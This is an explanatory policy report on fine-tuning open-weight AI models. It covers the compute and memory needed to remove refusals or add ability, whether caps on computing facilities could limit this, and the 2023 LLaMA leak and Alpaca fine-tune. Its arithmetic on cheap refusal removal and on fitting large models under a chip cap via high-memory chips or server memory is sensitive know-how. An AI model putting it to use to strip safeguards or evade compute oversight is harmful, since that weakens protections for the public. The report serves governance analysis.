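# Fine-tuning open-weight AI models for harm, and what limits on computing facilities can do about it

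## Open weights, fine-tuning and limits on computing facilities

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and change it. A common way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data or practice. People fine-tune open-weight models to handle minority languages or draft legal documents, and some do it to make the models stop refusing harmful requests. A facility cap limits the computing power or interconnection of a single AI facility, and is either agreed between states or imposed on them. Its supporters want to keep anyone from training dangerous new models unobserved. Once a capable model's weights are public, whether a cap still protects anyone depends largely on how much computing each kind of misuse takes.

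### Weights and the stages of training

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the output it should have produced, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers don't write the model's knowledge into it by hand. The developer ends up with a file of weights, stored as numbers. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the city government's notice *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

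AI models are trained in stages that differ greatly in cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the first stage pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, though people also use that term more loosely for any model before it is adapted further.

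The training after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an automatic check or a human judge rewards the attempts that succeed. Post-training also includes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and every use requires additional computing.

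Post-training used to be a small addition to the initial training run, but it is less so now. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot described its October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", most of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. "Fine-tuning" can therefore mean anything from an afternoon's work on a rented machine to a company's main research effort for a season.

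### Closed models and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface and get text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the same interface, but customers never receive the fine-tuned weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights and needs nothing further from the developer.

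An open-weight model doesn't have to meet all the requirements of an open-source one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Few developers release this much. Of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since people need only the weights to run and alter a model.

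In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. Other strong open-weight models are GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Mistral Large 4, and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

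### Which safeguards survive publication

A company that serves a closed model can monitor it for suspicious use, run filters (classifiers) on inputs and outputs, ban accounts, fix weaknesses as people find them, and withdraw the model. These safeguards all depend on controlling access. Publishing the weights ends that control permanently, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on.

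In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use two OpenAI releases to illustrate that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites that host model files can take one down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody else saved.

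Refusal training is one of two kinds of protection that remain when a model's weights are copied, because it consists of changes to the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them again, which is why AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible".

The other is to leave dangerous material, such as some virology, out of the training data. The model never learns it, so a later user has to teach it the material, whereas with an aligned model they would only need to remove its refusals. How well omission works seems to depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues think the research so far suggests that it works well for whole scientific domains but poorly for simple tendencies, such as toxic language. They treat hacking as an open question, because attack and defence require much the same knowledge.

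In one early case, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the older K3. The cuts lowered the score by about ten points, but the released model still scored nearly fifty points higher than K3. General programming skill apparently carries over to exploiting software, and a developer can't leave out that skill without giving up what most customers want the model for.

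### What open weights are good for

The properties that make an open-weight model hard to police also make it useful. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. Amazon (2026) reported in its announcement of Ergo that customers had asked for this, and for the freedom to adapt a model using their own data. A business that builds on a downloaded model also knows that its copy will stay the same, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or retire it.

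Open models also cost less, which matters most to people who could never train a model themselves. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the best closed model on a general index of ability, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla's examples of open AI in use include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A crop model small enough to run on a phone poses none of the dangers discussed here, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may well outweigh the added risk.

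Open weights also help safety research, since outsiders can run some experiments only on models whose weights they can get. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, whose release let independent researchers study a system close to the best of its day. They also list spreading power over AI as a benefit, since a handful of companies would otherwise decide who may use it and for what. These benefits don't show that any particular release is wise, but they do mean that keeping all weights closed has drawbacks, many of them for people who have no part in the danger.

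### Facility caps and the reasoning behind them

The case for a cap begins with arithmetic. Researchers measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The time a run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, ten thousand H100s would finish in under twelve days, while sixteen would need about twenty years. Quickly training a model of that class from scratch therefore takes thousands of chips.

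The chips in an ordinary large training run also have to be connected, because each handles a share of the work and they exchange results continually. Developers therefore put them close together on a very fast network. Some proposals limit the links between chips as well as the number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI hardware and found restrictions on bandwidth or delay in five.

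A building full of connected chips is hard to hide. Ten thousand H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip) draw about 10 megawatts and release it all as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a facility could fit on roughly 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling equipment of a kind that few buildings of that size have. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample.

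Inspectors can also count chips from the factory onwards, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, using only public information.

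In a typical scheme, states register AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities, and forbid large clusters anywhere else. Scher and colleagues set a very low limit of 16 H100-equivalents for clusters outside monitored facilities, while others would allow far larger clusters.

But facilities quickly become harder to spot as they get smaller. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection works reasonably well down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much harder below that, and that a determined state might hide even larger facilities. Chip registers would help with small facilities, but they have to account for chips already sold, and possibly a million of those have unknown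 owners.

### Removing refusals, adding ability, running at scale

How much limits on computing facilities matter for open weights depends on what someone wants to do with the weights. Public argument often confuses three quite different aims. An experiment showing that a model's refusals can be removed for a trivial sum doesn't show that anyone can make a weapons expert for a trivial sum, though readers may take it that way.

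**Removing refusals** makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The ability is already in the weights, so the training doesn't need to add knowledge. This kind of fine-tuning therefore takes the least computing, often a few chips for a few hours. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they think that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. A cap on computing facilities can do almost nothing to prevent this, because the work fits in an office and a limit strict enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of ordinary research and business.

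**Adding ability** through further training takes different amounts of data and computing depending on the ability. A little extra data may be enough to teach a narrow skill, but a broad gain in difficult, many-step work can take reinforcement learning on the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which the model makes a great many attempts and each one has to be graded. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot credits the gains partly to work on test environments and on checking their quality, so the company needed more than chips. A cap on computing could restrict training at this upper end, but it would have to cover further training as well as training from scratch. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower limit for further training. A cap would not affect ability that was already in the weights on release, or additions small enough to make on a few machines.

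**Running a model at scale** involves no training. One person can run a single copy cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Running thousands of copies continuously takes many more chips, so the number of chips available limits the number of copies. A cap on each facility limits how many copies run in one place, but it does not directly limit the total. Separate copies, unlike the chips in a training run, don't need to exchange results continually, so their owner can spread them over many small sites or rent the machines. Limiting the total would require counting chips across all sites or checking who rents them.

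"A few chips" is too low a figure for fine-tuning the very largest models, even when the only aim is to remove their refusals, because the whole model has to be loaded into memory. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so holding one copy takes 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. That many H100s would exceed the strictest proposed limit, but the limit counts computing speed, so using chips with more memory would get around it.

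## How much computing fine-tuning takes: the arithmetic

The computing needed for a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers count text in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits it. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. A simple rule gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

"Parameters" is another word for weights. Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The arithmetic includes only the parameters in that part, which are called active parameters. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 "experts" for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters as active.

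### Where the 6 comes from

To run text through a network, the computer multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight for every token. Inference requires only this process, called the forward pass.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. It starts at the last layer and works back to the first, doing two calculations at each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs to continue to the previous layer. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's own weights. Each takes about as many operations as the forward calculation, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

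The rule is approximate because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out the extra work done when programs short of memory discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which can take as many as two more operations per weight. These omissions matter little when comparing amounts of computing that differ by factors of thousands or millions.

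### Why low-rank adaptation saves more memory than arithmetic

Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added numbers. If a layer's weights form a grid W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 6,000 rows and 6,000 columns, or 36 million weights. If B is 6,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 6,000, together they hold 192,000 numbers, about half a percent as many as W.

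Since W stays fixed, the computer can skip calculating how the error depends on W's weights. It still has to run every token forward through the active weights and pass the error back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Each token therefore takes slightly more than 4 operations per active weight instead of 6, or about a third less computing.

The saving in memory is far larger, because ordinary training stores several numbers for every weight. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) list these numbers in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, which describes a full fine-tune of that model at the company Applied Compute. Each weight takes two bytes in its working form, four bytes in a more precise master copy, and another four bytes in total for two running averages that steer the updates. That makes ten bytes per weight, or 28 terabytes for the whole model. They report the same size for a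 saved checkpoint. A temporary buffer took a further four bytes per weight until they found a way to process it in pieces.

With low-rank adaptation, only the small added grids need the extra copies. The frozen weights can also be stored in compressed form, at one byte each or even half a byte. The memory needed falls by a factor of ten or twenty.

### A worked example

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The company's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists the model at 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753.3 billion parameters in the published file.

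Take a fine-tuning run of ten million tokens, roughly the length of seventy-five novels:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would finish the run in 6,000 seconds, or an hour and forty minutes. Low-rank adaptation would cut that to a little over an hour. Going through the same text three times would triple the time.

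The original training run took about 2.85 million times as much computing as the fine-tuning run. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), the technical report on the model from which GLM-5.2 descends, gives 28.5 trillion training tokens. With 40 billion active parameters, the rule puts the run at about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same H100 some 540 years. Training runs for other open-weight models are similar in size. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

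These figures understate what the original developer spent, because they cover only the final training run and leave out experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs made up less than half of that spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from all that work without paying for it.

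Some fine-tuning attempts fail, so a real project takes several times as much computing as a single successful run. But even a hundred tries at the ten-million-token run would take one H100 only about a week.

### Memory is the tighter limit

That H100 could not do the job, because GLM-5.2 doesn't fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the model takes up about 750 gigabytes. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (2025) likewise says that DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes at that precision.

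Holding GLM-5.2 in memory at 8 bits therefore takes ten H100s, which would finish the arithmetic in ten minutes at the same efficiency. The table gives the minimum number of chips for both models at different precisions. The last row assumes that the chips' own memory holds everything a full fine-tune has to store.

| What the chips hold | GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 80 GB chips | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 80 GB chips |
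|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.38 TB | 5 | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Weights at 8 bits | 0.75 TB | 10 | 2.8 TB | 35 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 1.5 TB | 19 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| Full fine-tune, 10 bytes per weight | 7.5 TB | 95 | 28 TB | 350 |

Real runs need more memory than this, because the chips also have to hold intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text, and compressed models usually keep some of their weights at higher precision. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training adapters for a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Split evenly, the weights should have taken 46 gigabytes per chip. They took 110 at first, because the software kept two copies of each compressed weight, and 56 after the company removed the second copy. Loading the model took ninety minutes at every launch, almost as long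 as the computation in the worked example.

Fine-tuning Kimi K3 also takes little computation. Training on ten million tokens takes 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over four hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilization. One chip is fast enough for the job, but it takes eighteen to hold the weights in memory at 4 bits.

A cap counted in H100-equivalents doesn't limit memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, 141 gigabytes. Sixteen H200s count as sixteen H100-equivalents, the strictest proposed limit, and have about 2.26 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits per weight, would fit with more than 800 gigabytes to spare. A cap that also counted memory would close this gap for AI chips, but not for the ordinary memory in a server.

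### Using ordinary server memory

Ordinary server memory is much slower than the memory on an AI chip, but it is cheap, and no export rule or proposed register treats it as an AI component. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts make up most of the weights, and each token uses only a few of them. A program can therefore keep the experts in server memory and the parts it uses more often on the chip.

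KVCache-AI, a group that develops open-source software for large models, did this with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. According to its developer notes, it fine-tuned the model on two consumer graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of server memory. The setup processed about 40 tokens per second. By the rule, an H100 at 40 percent would process around 1,700 per second on the slightly larger GLM-5.2. Ten million tokens would therefore take 69 hours without AI chips, compared with under two hours on the H100. KVCache-AI reports that a later version needs about half as much server memory.

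KVCache-AI tested the method on a medical exam, among other things. DeepSeek-V3's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 58 to 79 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format rather than medical knowledge. A much smaller model rose from 6 to 48 percent, and since 6 percent is worse than guessing, it was probably failing to answer in the expected form before training. KVCache-AI presents its results, each based on at most 20,000 examples, as evidence that the system works, not as a general finding about what such training can teach.

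The same approach works for running models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, tested it on open-weight models of up to 753 billion parameters, using chips ranging from the modest L4 to the B200. Their system processed text 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast as earlier systems of this kind. The slowdown from having too little chip memory is therefore partly a software problem that people are working to fix.

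### What sixteen H100s can do in a month

Sixteen H100s are also a useful measure of what a small group could do. Running for thirty days at 40 percent of peak speed, they perform

16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

That would be almost seven thousand runs like the one in the worked example. The same computing could instead train GLM-5.2 on about 70 billion tokens in a single run. The chips' combined 1.28 terabytes of memory would hold the model at 8 bits per parameter and leave room for adapters and intermediate results, but a full fine-tune would have to keep most of its extra copies in server memory.

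The 70 billion tokens that sixteen H100s could process in a month are only a quarter of one percent of what Zhipu used to train GLM-5, and the same chips would need 34 years for that whole run. But 70 billion tokens is still a lot of further training. When Zhipu's researchers switched GLM-5 to a way of handling long texts that takes less computing, they had to retrain the model to work with it. The main stage of that retraining took 20 billion tokens, less than a third of what the sixteen chips could process in a month, and the retrained model matched the old one on most of their long-text tests.

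A limit of sixteen H100s barely restricts someone who wants to remove refusals or teach a model a narrow subject from existing text. They would be more likely to run out of suitable text than of computing. Seventy billion tokens is over fifty billion words, and few specialised subjects have nearly that much written about them.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

The rule assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first produce that text by attempting tasks. Developers of models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro accept the extra computing for the gains it brings. GLM-5.3 likewise uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis notes that Zhipu attributes every gain to further training.

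Generating text takes 2 FLOP per active weight per token, against 6 for training, because it needs only the forward pass. But chips generate text very inefficiently. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, using each weight thousands of times after reading it from memory. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the active weights again for every token.

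An H100 can read about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. If each weight takes up one byte and requires two operations, a chip writing a single answer performs about 6.6 × 10¹² operations per second, less than one percent of its peak. Working on many answers at once raises this rate a great deal, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But each answer in progress also needs its own memory, which limits how many the chips can handle at once.

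Long tasks add further delays. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports that some attempts at programming tasks take hours, and that generating attempts is usually the bottleneck. The model also has to read the output of the programs it runs, which in some tasks is four times as long as what it writes. When the attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, the model learns little from them.

Two published runs show how far off the rule can be. In its announcement of software support for Kimi K3, the open-source group LMSYS (2026) described training adapters by reinforcement learning for twelve hours on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In each of 60 rounds, the model wrote 64 answers to mathematics problems. Each answer was at most 4,096 tokens long, so the total was under 16 million tokens. The model's score on a 30-question competition paper rose from 13 to 23. By the rule, training on that much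 text would take one H100 about seven hours. LMSYS used 768 chip-hours, more than a hundred times as many, on chips that are more than twice as fast. The run was a demonstration on the day the model came out, and it was probably inefficient because each round had only one answer per chip.

Prime Intellect's system, built for speed, came much closer to the rule's estimate. It trained GLM-5 on programming tasks using 28 servers of H200s, or 224 chips at eight per server. Each round had 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens and took just under five minutes. If every attempt ran to full length, the rule would give about a minute and a half on the same chips, so the real system took about three times as long as the rule's estimate. The ratio would be higher if the attempts were shorter. A sensible allowance for reinforcement learning is between a few times and a hundred times the rule's estimate,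 depending on the task and the skill of the engineers.

### Trillion-parameter models on a single server

Quite small clusters can nevertheless now do reinforcement learning on the largest models. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* reports that the research group Mind Lab trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 64 H800 chips, and that this took a tenth of the usual computing power. SphereLab (2026), a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, then fitted a model of the same size onto one server with eight B200s by keeping the original weights compressed and training only adapters. The laboratory has also run DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, on the same kind of machine.

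These runs show that the models fit and that training is stable, but they are weaker evidence of how much a model can learn this way. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that the newer Kimi K2.6 improved over about 200 rounds of training. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not improve noticeably, because it was already good at the tasks in the training set. Harder tasks would require longer attempts and more of them, for which a single server has too little capacity.

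A server with eight B200s has the arithmetic speed of about eighteen H100s, just over the strictest proposals' threshold of sixteen. Seven B200s would fall just under it and still have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

Sixteen H100s are slow for a large programme of reinforcement learning. In a month they perform as much arithmetic as Prime Intellect's 224 chips do in about two days, enough for roughly 600 rounds of training at the same efficiency. They would not reach that efficiency because they have too little memory. The 224 chips have about 32 terabytes, 25 times as much as the sixteen, and use much of it to keep many long attempts going at once.

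## The 2023 leak of LLaMA and the fine-tuning that followed

In March 2023, Meta's large language model LLaMA leaked, and within days many people who could never have trained such a model were adapting it. The case is old by the standards of AI, but the computing it took is unusually easy to estimate because Meta published the chip-hours for the original training and a Stanford team published them for the best-known fine-tune.

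### A restricted release and a torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for the weights, the company decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But successful applicants received the files themselves, so from then on Meta relied on their good behaviour. The screening may also have been light. The Decoder pointed to numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without much questioning.

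About a week later a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the model. Anyone who downloads a file by torrent can also pass it on, so there is no central copy to delete. Analytics India Magazine puts the post at 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March, while other accounts give 3 March. Somebody then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to mock the application process. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, inferred that the leaker was most likely someone with approved access. If so, the leak required no break-in, unlike the thefts that security assessments usually consider.

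Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also told reporters that it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune (2023).

Meanwhile Meta sent takedown requests. Hugging Face, which hosts model files, removed copies after a request on 6 March. Two weeks later GitHub took down a script that downloaded the model from another server. Neither removal affected the torrent or the copies already on people's machines.

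### Ordinary hardware within days

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It stores each weight in 4 bits, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion one to just under 8. The programmer Simon Willison ran the smaller model on a laptop that night, as he wrote in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*.

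Other people got LLaMA running on weaker machines almost at once. Willison (2023) logged their progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March someone ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. On 13 March it ran on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older phone was producing a token every second. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, one user fitted the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, onto a single A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100.

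These people were running the model without changing what it had learned. The model was awkward to use because LLaMA was a base model that continued whatever text it received. Someone who wanted a fact had to type the beginning of a sentence that the fact would complete. Willison called this "an enormous usability problem" and had been wondering how much it would cost to fix.

### Alpaca

On 13 March, about ten days after the leak, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues) described how a group at Stanford University had spent less than $600 in total to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions.

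The group spent most of its money on training examples. It started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. It gave these as samples to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI system, which generated 52,000 more for under $500. The training took three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100 to rent.

Three hours on eight chips is 24 chip-hours. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original training of the same model took 82,432 chip-hours on the same kind of chip, about 3,435 times as many. The paper also estimates that developing all four sizes took 2,048 A100s around five months, which comes to some 7.4 million chip-hours. The final training runs account for about a quarter of that.

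An H100 does roughly three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, so these figures can be compared with the strictest proposed facility cap, which is sixteen H100-equivalents.

| Work | A100 chip-hours | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All of Meta's development of LLaMA | about 7.4 million | about 18 years |
| Final run, 65 billion parameters | 1,022,362 | about 2 years 5 months |
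| Final run, 7 billion parameters | 82,432 | about 10 weeks |
| Alpaca | 24 | 30 minutes |

A cap at that level would have stopped Meta from developing LLaMA as it did, on a cluster equivalent to nearly 700 H100s. It would not have prevented Alpaca, which used the equivalent of fewer than three H100s. Nor would it have fully prevented the smallest LLaMA, since a group working under the cap could train a model of that size from scratch in a few months. Meta's cluster was also too small to detect reliably by satellite.

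Even 24 chip-hours was more than the training needed. Willison says the file of examples was 21.7 megabytes, which is roughly five million tokens. One A100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could process that much text in under half an hour, by the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Taori and colleagues themselves noted that more efficient training would lower the cost.

The group published its examples and its recipe but held back the fine-tuned weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also put up a public demonstration with a content filter and a hidden watermark in the output, though it recognised that people training their own version could avoid both. It later withdrew the demonstration, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", but anyone with the leaked weights could still follow the published recipe.

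### What the fine-tuning added

Taori and colleagues tested Alpaca against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model used to generate its training examples. The five student authors compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced which, on tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The result surprised the group and helps explain the excitement that spring, because it seemed that $600 was enough to produce a model as good as one of OpenAI's commercial models.

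The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-003 in a test that mostly rewarded well-written short answers. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions across 57 school and professional subjects, where guessing gets 25 percent, Touvron and colleagues report 35.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA before any fine-tuning and 77.4 percent for a model from the same OpenAI family as text-davinci-003. The 52,000 short examples used in fine-tuning could hardly have closed a gap of that size, since they amount to about one two-hundred-thousandth of the text in the original training run.

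Alpaca's mistakes fit this reading. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974, and it made things up more often than one would expect even from text-davinci-003. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because its training examples were short, and Taori and colleagues observe that it reflects the general style of those examples.

There is some evidence on the other side. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their own largest model on instructions, and its score on the same multiple-choice questions rose from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from learning how to answer such questions, but a model that handles questions better is more useful in practice, whatever the reason. Instruction tuning most likely made the model's existing knowledge much easier to get at and added little to it. For misuse, this means that the original weights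 mostly determine how much a cheap fine-tune of this kind can achieve.

Alpaca also depended on Meta's weights and on a stronger closed model from OpenAI to imitate, neither of which its makers had paid to develop. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its models to develop competitors, which is one reason the Stanford group barred commercial use of Alpaca. Criminals are less likely than universities to be deterred by such terms.

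### Vicuna, QLoRA and the Google memo

Other groups soon adapted LLaMA. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) describes several of these models, including a version of Alpaca made with low-rank adaptation, a Chinese version with 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on existing conversations that people had had with a chatbot and shared online.

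In May 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA, which extended this kind of fine-tuning beyond the small models. A full fine-tune of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, at ten bytes per weight, needs about 650 gigabytes of memory, or nine 80-gigabyte chips. QLoRA combines low-rank adaptation with weights compressed to 4 bits, which reduces the model's weights to 33 gigabytes, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a single chip. The compressed training runs on trillion-parameter models in 2026 use the same approach.

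That month a memo also leaked in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people working in the open. It was one employee's opinion, but others held similar views. Schneier's *Open-Source LLMs* said that as outsiders built on LLaMA, power was shifting away from the companies that could afford tens of thousands of processors.

The prediction has turned out half right. The best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best closed ones, but developers narrowed the gap with large training runs of their own. Cheap fine-tuning spread the results of those runs but did not replace them. By the rule, Kimi K2 took about five times as much computing as the largest LLaMA.

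### The senators' letter and the evidence of harm

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their US Senate letter (2023), they accused the company of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They argued that a leak was predictable and that Meta should have planned for one. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but thought companies could, for now, control closed models better.

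Their main complaint about the model was that it refused very few requests. ChatGPT declined to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The leak is therefore not evidence of how hard safeguards are to remove, since LLaMA had hardly any. Researchers had to study that question on later models.

The senators asked how many people Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the files spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. The last option would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would also have ruled out much of the research that the release was for.

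The letter gives little evidence of actual harm. Most of its examples involve other systems, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. Two involve LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford's demonstration had given wrong and troubling answers. The letter describes misuse by spammers and cybercriminals only as "easy to imagine". *Runaway LLaMA* adds the example of a chatbot that users prompted into hate speech, though the chatbot's maker said that he had downloaded the model legitimately.

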